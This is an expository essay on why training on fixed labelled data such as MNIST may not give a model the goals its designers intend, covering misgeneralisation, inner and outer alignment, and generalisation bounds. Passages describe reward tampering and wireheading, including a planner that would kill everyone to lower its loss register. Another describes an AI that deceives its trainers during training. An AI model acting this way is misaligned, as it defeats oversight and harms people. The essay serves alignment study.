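# Why training on a fixed labelled dataset may not produce the goals its designers intended

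## Training a network to read handwritten digits

Supervised learning makes a computer program from examples. Its designers collect a set of inputs, pair each with the answer they count as correct, and let an automatic procedure adjust a program until its answers agree with theirs. These pairs form a labelled dataset, which is fixed if nobody adds to it during training. The procedure selects for agreement with the labels on those examples, but the designers usually also want good answers on inputs that nobody labelled. If the program is going to act in the world, they also want it to pursue the goal they had in mind. Whether training for agreement on the examples achieves these other aims is a question in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Reading handwritten digits is a small case in which every part of the problem is easy to see.

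### Images, labels and weights

The usual dataset for this task is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes each image as a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, where each pixel is a number from 0 (white background) to 255 (black ink). Each input is therefore a list of 784 numbers, and its label, a numeral from 0 to 9, is the answer that goes with it.

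A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Cotra explains how the formula works in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*. The network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It does this many times with different weights, and the results become the inputs to the next layer, which does the same. One network in the MNIST table of results has 800 such sums in its middle layer and ten outputs, one per digit. With 784 inputs, that makes 784 × 800 + 800 × 10 = 635,200 weights, not counting some additive constants. A last step turns the ten outputs into probabilities that add up to one.

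Every setting of the weights gives a different program, and Cotra describes training as a search through these candidate programs for one that scores well. The score here is the cross-entropy loss. For a single image it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the image carries the label 3 and the network gives 3 a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. A blind guess, with 0.1 on each digit, would cost 2.30. The loss on the whole dataset is the average over its N images:

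L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its label. This is the training objective, the number that training pushes down, and it depends on the network only through the probabilities on the correct labels.

Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. The weights start at random values, so the first answers are worthless. For each weight, gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It usually does this using a small batch of images at a time, and repeats the step many thousands of times. The learned algorithm is the procedure that the final weights carry out, including how the network recognises a 3, which nobody wrote a rule for.

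A network could in principle lower its loss just by memorizing the training images, so designers hold back some images for testing. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the test images are not used to adjust the weights. Wagstaff (2025) reports in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* that the best accuracy on the test images is 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000, and considers the problem effectively solved.

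A test score like this is decent evidence of how well a network will read more digits of the same sort. The makers of MNIST prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost for about 25 years. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them in *Cold Case* and tested a version of LeNet-5, an early digit-reading network. It misread 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the reconstructed ones. Across several methods, error rates were slightly higher on the reconstructed images, but the methods' ranking stayed mostly the same.

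### Two groups of writers

MNIST exists because an earlier dataset did not separate how well a program reads digits from how well it copes with a new group of writers. In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help it find out whether machines could read handwritten census forms. NIST gathered handwriting samples on a standard form. According to Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992), in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*, 2,100 of the Bureau's 3,400 permanent field workers returned theirs, and 500 high-school students filled in the same kind of form during class. For a 1992 comparison of recognition systems, NIST sent out the field workers' digits for training and kept the students' digits for the test. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the training and test data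 therefore came from different populations.

Most of the entrants remarked that the test digits looked different and were harder to read. Grother (1993), in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, measured the difference by running one classifier on every combination of the two groups, always testing on writers whose digits it had not trained on. (The classifier worked by comparing a new image with stored examples, so no gradient descent came into it.)

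| Training digits | Error on Census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census workers' | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students' | 3.5% | 3.8% |

A designer who tested only on digits from more Census workers would have expected an error of 1.7%, but the error on the students' digits was four times that. One reason was that the European seven, which has a bar through its stem, was far more common among the students. Kodak entered two systems that differed only in that one had extra crossed sevens in its training set. Wilkinson and colleagues report that this addition cut the error on the students' digits from 4.7% to 4.1%.

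The students may not have had worse handwriting. NIST had used an older program to cut the Census workers' digits out of their forms, and that program failed more often, mainly where characters touched. It delivered 9% fewer digits, and the missing ones may well have been the hard ones. Grother therefore treats the difference between the writers as only a possible explanation. The cause makes no difference to a network in training, since the images it receives differ either way.

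The training distribution is the range of situations that training examples come from, together with how often each one occurs. An input from outside that range is out of distribution. The students' digits were out of distribution for a classifier trained on the Census workers' digits. They were also probably closer to what the Bureau cared about, since Wilkinson and colleagues thought the students' attitude to the form was more typical of the general public than that of motivated Census staff.

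Data from outside the training distribution is often, but not always, harder to classify. For example, how often each digit appears can change even when the handwriting stays the same. Wagstaff assembled US postal codes from digits in the NIST collection and found that 8 and 9 were much rarer in them than in the MNIST test set. This shift seems to have done no harm. One of the classifiers misread fewer five-digit codes than expected from its error rate on single digits, and Wagstaff thinks the different mix of digits probably contributed.

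LeCun and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by mixing the two groups, because they argued that sensible conclusions should not depend on which samples are used for training and which for testing. Their training set has 30,000 digits from each group, their test set has 5,000 from each, and no writer appears in both sets. (Their web page seems to list the halves of the test set in the wrong order. Yadav and Bottou traced the first 5,001 images to students and the rest to only 48 Census employees.) Mixing the groups is a reasonable way to compare learning methods, but it removed the only part of the test that had measured performance on a new population.

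### Four things that are easy to confuse

Suppose a postal service wants a machine to sort letters by their handwritten postal codes. Its designers want each letter to reach the right place, and probably want the service to be about equally good everywhere. Wagstaff's results show how much these goals can differ from accuracy on single digits. The best network in that comparison misread 0.83% of the MNIST test digits but 3.0% of the postal codes, because one wrong digit makes the whole code wrong. Its errors were also uneven, ranging from almost none for codes in Vermont to 8% in a sector around Los Angeles. The training labels identify only single digits, so they contain no information about whether letters arrive or how errors are distributed across regions.

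The labels record decisions. Wilkinson, Garris and Geist describe a system for labelling the students' digits in which a machine proposed most of the labels and a person checked every one. When someone classified 10,000 of these digits at about two per second, 1.57% of the answers disagreed with the official labels. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* reports that a fair number of the digits in an older US Postal Service dataset look unrecognisable to humans, though each has a label.

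The designers choose which loss formula to apply to the labels. The MNIST page lists two networks with the same layout, trained on images distorted in the same way. The one trained with squared error misread 0.9% of the test digits, and the one trained with cross-entropy misread 0.7%.

The sorting machine runs only the learned algorithm. The labels and the loss formula shaped the network's weights during training, but the network doesn't use them when it reads digits in a sorting office. It turns 784 numbers into ten by whatever procedure training produced.

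Two different procedures can have the same loss. Suppose that in some dataset (MNIST is not like this) every 3 is written with a thick pen and every other digit with a thin one, in both the training and test images. Network A classifies digits by shape, while network B outputs 3 if the stroke is thick and otherwise uses shape to choose among the other nine digits. If both networks assign a probability of 0.99 to the correct label for every image, both have a loss of −ln 0.99, about 0.01, and classify every test image correctly. But if a 3 is written with a thin pen, A still classifies it correctly, while B labels it as another digit, perhaps an 8. B also labels an 8 written with a thick pen as a 3.

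Every label in this example is correct, and gradient descent has worked as intended. A and B have equal loss, and the test score doesn't favour either one. If a real training run ended at A, something other than the loss would have to explain why. Stroke width is a proxy here, meaning that it is correlated with what the designers want in the training data but may not be elsewhere. Experiments with photographs have shown that some real classifiers rely on such proxies.

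### Wrong objectives, wrong lessons and wrong goals

Writers on AI safety usually distinguish two ways a trained system can end up doing something its designers did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls them goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. In goal misspecification, the goal that developers or users give the system is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend. In one experiment the report cites, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being right. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws "incorrect general lessons from its training data". In the report's example, a game-playing agent that had always found a coin in the same spot kept heading there after researchers moved the coin.

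Misspecification and misgeneralisation can both occur in digit recognition. If the people labelling MNIST had marked every crossed seven as a 4, a network that called crossed sevens 4s would have learned exactly what the labels contained, so the fault would be a misspecified objective. In the thick-pen case, the network learned the wrong rule from correct labels. By the usual convention this is misgeneralisation, because the feedback was correct on the examples the system actually received. The distinction is not entirely firm, since a dataset with no thin 3s could also be seen as a poor statement of what the designers wanted, which would make the thick-pen case misspecification too.

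Whether it is a case of *goal* misgeneralisation depends on the definition. The phrase about general lessons is loose enough to cover network B, but other definitions are stricter. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reserve the term for a learned program that "competently pursues an undesired goal", with good results in training and bad ones in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) places the fault in the system's internal representation of its goal, which does not match the goal used in training even though the system behaved correctly on the training examples.

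An ordinary digit classifier has no goals in the everyday sense. It receives an image and returns ten probabilities. It does not weigh actions by their results, and it would not try to make thick pens more common. When network B is given a thin 3, it misclassifies the image and does nothing further. A system with a wrong goal could do more harm, because it could keep acting skilfully towards an end that nobody chose. So evidence that classifiers learn wrong rules does not by itself show that other systems will learn wrong goals. That claim needs a separate argument, beginning with what it would mean for a learned algorithm to have a goal.

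The phrase "learned objective" can hide this step because it has two meanings. Sometimes it means the goal that a trained system ends up with, as in the definition from Shah and colleagues, and sometimes it means a function that designers have trained on labelled data and that something else then tries to maximise. The second is more clearly called a learned score. Network B can supply a learned score without having a goal. Suppose a separate program alters the pixels of a blank image, step by step, to raise the probability B gives for the digit 3. The program does the optimising, and B only calculates the probability. Since that probability rises with the width of the stroke, the program may well produce a thick smear that no person would read as a 3.

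## Whether a labelled dataset can say what its designers want

In the thick-pen example, correct labels could not distinguish network A from network B, which relies partly on stroke width, but adding a few thin 3s to the dataset would have. One possible conclusion is that correct labels do capture what the designers want, but a fixed dataset captures too little of it. Two alignment researchers, Ramana Kumar and Alex Turner, debated a version of this idea in online comments in 2022.

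Someone in the discussion said that loss functions don't capture what people really want. Turner thought that loss functions and wants are different types of thing, and so doubted that it means anything to ask whether one matches the other. Turner asked for a concrete example of a loss function that did capture a want, and Kumar gave tic-tac-toe and digit recognition.

### A label for every possible image

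Kumar's digit function labels every 96 by 96 pixel greyscale image, with 256 shades per pixel, as a numeral from 0 to 9 if it is an unambiguous digit and as X if it isn't. There are 256^9216 such images, a number more than 22,000 digits long, so nobody could write the function out, and Kumar did not know how to program it. Kumar claimed only that this function, if someone had it, would capture what Kumar wants from a digit classifier, at least for some uses, such as reading text from a camera of that resolution.

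Thin 3s and thick 8s are among the images, so the function is enough to distinguish A from B. A real dataset contains only a tiny part of the function. Kumar thought that a smaller dataset whose labels agree with the function, and a loss calculated from that dataset, also capture what he wants, though imperfectly. Training may stop at a network that still misclassifies some of the labelled images (suboptimality), or the network may fit all of them but misclassify other images, as B does (generalisation failure).

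The labels in existing datasets don't quite match Kumar's function, even on the images those datasets contain. MNIST has no X label. The unrecognisable digits in the old Postal Service data would presumably all be X under Kumar's function, but each is labelled with a numeral.

### Turner's replies

Turner's main reply was that a loss supplies updates to a network and does not represent what anyone wants. Suppose a network is given an image of a 3 and assigns probability 0.8 to 3 and 0.2 to 8. With the usual last step, which exponentiates the ten outputs and divides by their sum, the loss −ln p pushes the output for 3 up and the output for 8 down, each in proportion to 0.2. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to produce that effect. The label influences the network only through these pushes, so the values Kumar's function has for images the network is never shown do not influence it.

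This account of how training works is right, but it may not refute Kumar, who asked what type of thing a desire for good classification is, if a table of images and labels is the wrong type. Turner did not know, but was sure that it was not the type of a loss function. A more modest sense of "capture" survives the objection, since anyone who had Kumar's function could use it to mark any classifier's answers. Turner granted something close to this, that using the function itself as the classifier would give the behaviour people want on every image.

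Even in the modest sense, the function captures only part of what a designer wants, because it does not rank mistakes. A postal service would probably much rather have an unclear 3 come back as X, so that a clerk looks at the envelope, than have it come back as an 8. Kumar's function counts both answers as equally wrong.

Turner also pointed out that if the architecture is flexible enough, some models that fit the data are unsafe. This is true, and B is a mild case, but it is mainly an objection to the small dataset, where Kumar had already conceded the point, and much less to the complete function. Two classifiers that agree with the complete function on every image give the same answers, so they could differ only in how they reach those answers or in side effects. Side effects are still of some concern, because no table of images and labels rules them out. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner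 Alignment, Prospectus*, lists among the dangers a model that learns to interfere with its own hardware, for example by accessing computer memory in a pattern that corrupts neighbouring cells.

In one reply, Turner imagined a model whose plans all aim to keep the number in the computer's loss register as low as possible over time. Turner said such a model would kill everyone and then tamper with the register. Seizing control of one's own score is called wireheading. The model would have an incentive to tamper because the loss −ln p never falls below zero, so perfect digit reading gives a loss of exactly 0, while an ordinary 32-bit register can hold a number around −3.4 × 10³⁸.

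Turner called the assumption behind this scenario unrealistic, and a digit classifier makes no plans anyway. But the example shows that a function that is excellent for marking answers can be a terrible target for a planner. The example also depends on what "loss" refers to, because a planner that cared about its answers actually agreeing with Kumar's function would gain nothing by altering a register. Such a planner might still prefer a world that supplied only blank images, since X would then always be correct.

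### Perfect optimisation and unlimited data

The argument about tic-tac-toe depended on a technical definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) divided alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designers intend. Inner alignment means that the trained system's goal matches the training objective. The paper applied the term "inner alignment" only to mesa-optimisers, which are learned algorithms that themselves search for outputs scoring well on some internal objective.

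*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines an objective as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is aligned with human intentions. This is a demanding standard, because an objective fails it if even one optimal model is misaligned.

For digits, whether the cross-entropy loss meets the definition depends on where the infinite data comes from. If the data includes every possible image with Kumar's label, the loss seems to meet it. Network B is no longer optimal once the data includes a thin 3, and only networks that read digits as Kumar wants remain optimal. But if the data comes from a source in which every 3 is thick, B stays optimal and the loss doesn't meet the definition. Hubinger has explained that he meant all data, not just more of the training data. On that reading, though, the definition assumes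 away the problem with a fixed dataset, which is that it contains no thin 3s.

Kumar's tic-tac-toe reward is +1 when X has won, −1 when O has won, and 0 on every other turn. If Kumar wants X to win in as few turns as possible, this reward doesn't quite express that, because the total is +1 whether X wins on the fifth turn of the game or the ninth. It would need an addition, such as a discount that makes later rewards worth less.

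Turner did not raise this, and was willing to accept the example when tic-tac-toe is treated as a mathematical abstraction, but objected to it when a physical machine plays the game. The models that are optimal under the reward then include one that sets the reward to +1 directly and one that repeatedly shows itself a picture of a won game, so the reward is not outer aligned by Hubinger's definition. Turner added that even a model that played perfectly in training could do something catastrophic afterwards, so tic-tac-toe would count as an unsolved alignment problem, which it plainly isn't in practice.

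This is a good argument against using the definition to predict what training will produce, because actual tic-tac-toe programs are nowhere near finding the strategies that make the reward fail. It is a weaker argument against using the definition as a warning about much more capable systems, for which tampering might be possible.

### Loss as a chisel

Later that year Turner made a general case against the two-part division. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) describes a plan in which designers write a loss function that captures what they want very precisely, then train an AI to care only about that objective. Turner thinks the plan creates much of its own difficulty. An AI that wants high marks from a grader of diamond-making plans, rather than diamonds, has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates, so the designers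 now need a grader with no exploitable errors. On this view, they would do better to train an AI that cares about diamonds.

Turner compares a loss function to a chisel instead of a plan. Loss functions "chisel circuits into networks", and a chisel does not have to look like the statue. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Lifting the paws is not the trainer's goal, but rewarding it helps the dog learn to stand.

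Designers of digit readers already seem to choose training data partly to shape what the network learns. The MNIST results include networks trained on artificially distorted digits, which no writer had produced. Adding such images would be odd if the dataset were supposed to describe the mail faithfully.

Turner's evidence that goals do not usually copy the training signal comes mainly from people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not trying to activate his brain's reward circuitry, although that circuitry helped form his values. Turner counts this as roughly one bit of evidence, which would double the odds that the claim is true. That seems about right, since brains and trained networks differ in many ways.

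Hubinger has conceded much of this. In a passage that Turner quotes, Hubinger says the "biggest mistake" is the assumption built into the terminology that an aligned model is made in one way, by finding an aligned loss function and then a model that optimises for it. Paul Christiano, whose description of the plan Turner was criticising, clarified that the reward need not match what people want exactly, but must track it closely enough, in the situations the AI can reach, that the AI cannot predict where the two differ.

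Turner discusses the question of labels in a dialogue he wrote with an imagined Hubinger, which the real Hubinger called a reasonable representation. In the dialogue, an AI learns to run mazes with a gold coin at the end, while a person watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it reaches the coin properly. The same rewards would also fit the goal of touching any metal disc. Turner argues that this ambiguity does no harm if the AI comes to care about gold coins. The imagined Hubinger agrees, but expects that in practice the designers would need more data to rule out silver coins.

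Designers still have to choose a training signal that shapes the system as they intend. One reader of Turner's essay accepted his account of how losses work and concluded that alignment is harder than people thought, because designers have even less control over the result. Another, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied that the paper's team had understood the mechanism all along and that calling a reward an "objective" was a choice of words. The paper does distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, "if it optimizes for anything at all". Much of the disagreement is therefore about emphasis. Turner makes a strong case against demanding a perfect grader, but he doesn't provide a way to tell the intended goal from an unintended one when the training signal is the same for both.

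### Wrong objective or wrong data

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in a discussion with Abram Demski that when training goes wrong, it is often impossible to say whether the loss function or the dataset is at fault. Wentworth's example is a classifier of labelled images whose objective swaps the labels before calculating the error. Everyone would call that objective wrong, but swapping the labels in the dataset has exactly the same effect.

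With digits, let s be the rule that turns 4 into 7 and 7 into 4 and leaves the other numerals alone. The loss becomes

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(s(yᵢ) | xᵢ)

This sum is the same whether s is a line in the training program or a mistake the labellers made. The two cases have the same loss at every setting of the weights, so gradient descent takes the same steps and, from the same starting weights and batches, arrives at the same network. Wentworth concluded that a training objective cannot be aligned or misaligned independently of the data.

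The same reasoning applies to missing data. If each image has a weight wᵢ in the sum and every thin 3 has weight zero, the loss is the same, up to a constant factor, as the loss on a dataset without thin 3s. The thick-pen dataset can therefore look like a bad objective that gives no weight to reading thin 3s.

The equivalence applies to what training does, but not to how designers repair the fault. A designer who finds the swap in the program can delete it in a minute, but to fix a dataset with no thin 3s, the designer must first suspect that thin 3s matter and then collect some. Changing the formula can't supply information about images that nobody gathered. Whether we call the missing 3s a fault in the objective or in the data is a matter of convention, and the choice doesn't change what the repair requires.

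### Whether every inner failure is an outer one

Wentworth went further, arguing that if outer alignment covers both the objective and the data, then solving it means that the best-scoring system is what people want. Any remaining bad behaviour must then come from training failing to find that system. The only inner problem left would be a learned optimiser that exploits imperfections in the training search, and everything else that people call an inner failure would count as an outer one.

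The drawback of this convention is that it makes the outer category very broad. No training set matches the world exactly, so almost any failure in use counts as a failure to specify the data. The term "inner alignment" was introduced for the worry that a capable system might learn a wrong goal from correct feedback, but this convention classifies most such cases as outer failures.

Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, considers classifying failures by how the original reward function would score the new behaviour. Bad behaviour would be an outer failure if it scored high and an inner failure if it scored low. This works when the new situation resembles the old one, such as playing Go against a person after training against a program. When the situations differ a lot, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function, which makes the distinction less clear. Ngo therefore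 also proposes classifying failures by their cause. A failure is outer if the training rewards were wrong, and inner if the system's inductive biases (its tendency to learn some fitting solutions and not others) were mainly responsible.

The choice of convention changes the verdict even for digits:

| Convention | Crossed sevens labelled as 4s | Every 3 in the data is thick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ngo, by cause | Outer | Inner |
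| Hubinger, infinite data of every kind | Outer | Neither: a failure of robustness |
| Wentworth, objective and data together | Outer | Outer |

Hubinger says "neither" because network B is not a learned optimiser, so his definition of inner alignment does not apply to it. He uses "robustness" to mean performing well on the training objective even outside the training distribution.

Researchers' intuitions about outer and inner failures are no more consistent than the definitions. Rohin Shah asked more than ten alignment researchers about a hypothetical AI that writes changes to code. During training, people always judge correctly whether a change is useful. Once deployed, the AI forces people to spend all day approving useless changes. Most of the researchers called this an outer failure. Shah then added that the AI had noticed it was in training and had written useful changes to trick people,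 and almost everyone called that an inner failure. But the second story only adds detail to the first, so the failure can't be clearly outer in the first and clearly inner in the second. Shah advised researchers to stop sorting failures this way and talk directly about things like feedback quality and the range of the data.

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* suggests a compromise, which is to decide in advance what the reward function and the training process are each responsible for. The essay notes that people feel they shouldn't have to give a narrow AI examples that teach it not to kidnap anyone. Designers of a digit reader probably feel the same about pen width. The feeling is reasonable, but acting on it leaves the job to the training process, with no assurance that the process will do it.

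The terms have since changed meaning again. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, uses "outer alignment" for the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and "inner alignment" for ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. In this usage, digit recognition has almost no outer alignment problem, because a person can label nearly any digit by sight. The difficulty is all in how the network handles images that nobody has looked at.

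The disputants agree about that difficulty. Kumar listed generalisation failure as one of the ways a dataset falls short. Turner thinks the central problem of alignment is controlling how an AI generalises. Demski stresses that nobody has a formal result connecting the training objective to the goal a learned optimiser ends up with, and told Wentworth that they disagreed only about how to classify the problem. However one interprets the loss, a finite set of labels does not determine what a network does with the rest of Kumar's images, because a vast number of functions fit the labels equally well.

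## What the labels leave undecided on new inputs

A finite dataset does support firm conclusions about images that nobody has labelled, as long as those images come from the same source as the labelled ones. Suppose designers finish training a classifier, then draw n fresh images independently from some distribution and count its mistakes. Call the measured error R̂ and the true error R, which is the fraction of images it would misread over the whole distribution. An inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the gap between the two. In the version that Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) use in their lecture notes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

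|R̂ − R| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The MNIST test set has n = 10,000 images. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so ln(2/δ) is about 3.69 and the right-hand side is √(3.69/20,000), or about 0.0136. The true error therefore lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one. The version of LeNet-5 that misclassified 0.82% of the test images should misclassify at most about 2.2% of further images from the same distribution. The calculation does not depend on how the classifier works or how many weights it has.

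The calculation assumes that the designers chose the classifier without looking at the test images. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* explains two problems that arise when this isn't true. Each test has some chance of giving a misleading score, so if researchers test 20 classifiers on the same images, one may well score too high by chance. A researcher who designs the next network after seeing the last one's score is also using information about the test images. Researchers have used MNIST's test images this way for decades. Even so, LeNet-5's error was only 0.26 points higher on the reconstructed images than on the official ones, so the practical effect seems small.

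The 1.4-point margin is also correct only if the images are independent draws, and half of MNIST's test images come from only 48 people. The margin is probably wider for digits by new writers.

The most important condition here is that the distribution stays the same. Suppose Grother's error of 1.7% on Census workers' digits had come from 10,000 test images. Hoeffding's inequality would then put the true error on such digits below about 3.1%. That bound would not cover the students' digits, and the same classifier misread 6.8% of those. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) notes that Hoeffding's inequality does not hold across two distributions, so the standard error bound doesn't either.

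### A bound for a new group of writers

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does cross from one distribution to another. They call the distribution with labels the source and the new one the target, and they consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image is a 3. Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H satisfies

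ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) + λ

The left-hand side is the error of h on target images, which is what the designers want to know. The terms on the right are:

| Term | Meaning | What designers need to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε_S(h) | Error of h on source images | Labelled source images |
| ½D | How differently the classifiers in H behave on the two kinds of image | Unlabelled images of both kinds |
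| The square-root term | Allowance for estimating D from only m images of each kind | The number m, and d, which measures how flexible H is |
| λ | Lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves | Labels for target images |

Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. D is twice the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair. The flexibility d, called the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of images that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way.

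The thick-pen dataset shows how the terms work. Suppose H contains only two classifiers, A, which answers yes when the shape is a 3, and B, which answers yes when the stroke is thick. They always agree on source images, but the target writers pick thick or thin pens at random, so A and B disagree on half of the target images. Then D = 2 × (½ − 0) = 1. λ is 0, because A makes no mistakes on either kind of image. With plenty of unlabelled images the square-root term is also close to 0, so the bound on target error is about ½ for both classifiers. That matches B's true target error but is far too pessimistic for A, whose true target error is 0. Unlabelled images from the new writers are therefore enough to show that something could go wrong, but not which classifier is faulty.

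Neither the source labels nor any number of unlabelled target images can determine λ. In parts of Europe, for example, people write a 1 with a long upstroke that makes it look much like an American 7. Suppose such images make up 5% of the mail in two countries, and that they are 7s in one and 1s in the other. Every classifier must then misclassify each one in one country or the other, so λ is at least 0.05, even if the images are identical.

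Ben-David and colleagues expected the correct labels to differ little between distributions in practice, as when email users mostly agree about what counts as spam. This is sensible for digits too, but it is an assumption about labels that nobody has collected. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out that if λ is too large, the classifier is not guaranteed to do well on the target. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that λ is usually intractable to compute, and replaces it with the distance between the two labelling rules. Measuring that distance also requires target labels.

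For neural networks, the bound is also too large to be informative. If d for the digit network equalled its number of weights, 635,200, and the designers had 60,000 unlabelled images of each kind, the square-root term alone would be about 63, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Dive into Deep Learning says that measures like d, applied in the straightforward way, can't explain why deep networks generalise.

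### Counting the labellings that fit

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the distribution stays the same, and the bound for new distributions is only informative if λ is small. Without some assumption of this sort, the labels place no limit on the remaining images. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove this by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and m of the inputs have labels. Each of the other n − m inputs could have any of the k labels, so exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the data. For any unlabelled input and any label, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions give the input that label, which is a share of 1/k.

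There are 2^73,728 images of the size Kumar considered, and 11 labels if X is one of them. A dataset of 60,000 such images leaves 11^(2^73,728 − 60,000) functions that fit it perfectly. For any thin 3 outside the dataset, one eleventh of these functions label it a 3, one eleventh label it an 8, and so on for the other labels. These shares would be the same with ten times as many labelled images.

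Most people would want to rule out nearly all of these functions as absurdly complicated, but a smaller example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows why this is harder to justify than it looks. Someone observes that a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 has f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives f(0) = 0. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking remainders after division by 19, fits just as well and gives f(0) = 9.

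According to learning theory, choosing from a small family of functions helps avoid overfitting, which means doing much better on the training data than on new data. The family ax + b contains 361 functions, and only f(x) = x fits the three observations. The family x³ − 4x² + ax + b also contains 361, and only the second function fits. The theory doesn't determine which small family to prefer, even though the second family looks contrived.

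The no-free-lunch theorems show that if every possible function is equally likely, no learning method beats chance on inputs outside its training set. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) relates a method's success on such inputs to how well the method matches the functions that occur in the real world. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) rejects the sceptical conclusion that all learning methods are equally unjustified. It argues that the theorems show instead that any method that works only from data must have an inductive bias. The best digit networks make very few mistakes on MNIST's test images, so their bias suits handwriting.

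Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies to a series of learning problems. However many problems a designer has already seen solved, every function remains possible for the next one, so a bias's past successes can't justify it on their own. They conclude that some bias has to come from outside the data.

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to illustrate this difficulty. An object is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those that nobody examines before the date are blue. Similarly, a rule that labels images correctly until 2030 and labels every later image an 8 fits any dataset that exists today.

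Goodman also found a problem even closer to the thick-pen case. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried to recover properties such as colours from a record of which experiences resemble each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nelson Goodman*, Carnap's method fails to pick out green if green never appears without black.

### Two goals with the same best policy

Counting shows that labels don't determine a system's answers on new inputs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about goals. It uses a causal influence diagram to describe training. This is a graph that links facts about the world, the system's decision and a utility (the score the decision receives). A policy is a rule for making the decision from what the system observes. A system is robustly capable on a set of distributions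 if it uses an optimal policy on each one.

Suppose a system must tell 3s from 8s, and every 3 in the training images is red and every 8 is blue. Let the utility U give one point for the answer that matches the shape, and let Ũ give one point for the answer that matches the colour. The designers may train on several mixtures, perhaps with 3s making up half the images in one and 90% in another. Under both utilities, the optimal policies in every mixture are those that answer 3 to a red 3 and 8 to a blue 8, whatever they would do with a blue 3. Friedl and colleagues use the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases like this, where two utilities have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution.

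Now suppose the colours are reversed, so that every 3 is blue and every 8 is red. Any policy that is optimal under Ũ now answers 8 to every 3 and 3 to every 8. It scores 0 under U, where a perfect score is 1. Ũ therefore diverges substantially from U, which means that on at least one distribution every policy that maximises Ũ is very suboptimal under U. (Friedl and colleagues don't give a threshold for "very".)

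They combine these definitions in Lemma 1. Suppose that the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and that training may output any system that is robustly capable on the training distributions. Then training may output a system that pursues Ũ on new distributions. They prove this by considering a system that maximises Ũ everywhere. Its policies are also optimal under U on the training distributions, so training may output it, but it fails when the colours are reversed.

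The lemma's conclusion that training may produce a colour reader follows directly from its assumption about what training may produce. The lemma gives no probability for that outcome, and real training is not indifferent among the solutions that fit. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The lemma would therefore not apply to this example if the developers knew that their training method always favoured shape over colour. The abstract's claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest system with certainty sounds more sweeping, but the theorem includes the indifference condition.

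Lemma 1 also uses a weak definition of a goal, under which a system pursues Ũ if its policies are the ones that maximise Ũ. An ordinary classifier that uses colour meets this definition, so the lemma doesn't show that training could produce a system with a wrong goal in any stronger sense.

### The correct answer and the labeller's answer

Few datasets have colours that match the digits perfectly. But whenever people supply the labels, predicting what the labeller would say fits those labels at least as well as predicting the truth.

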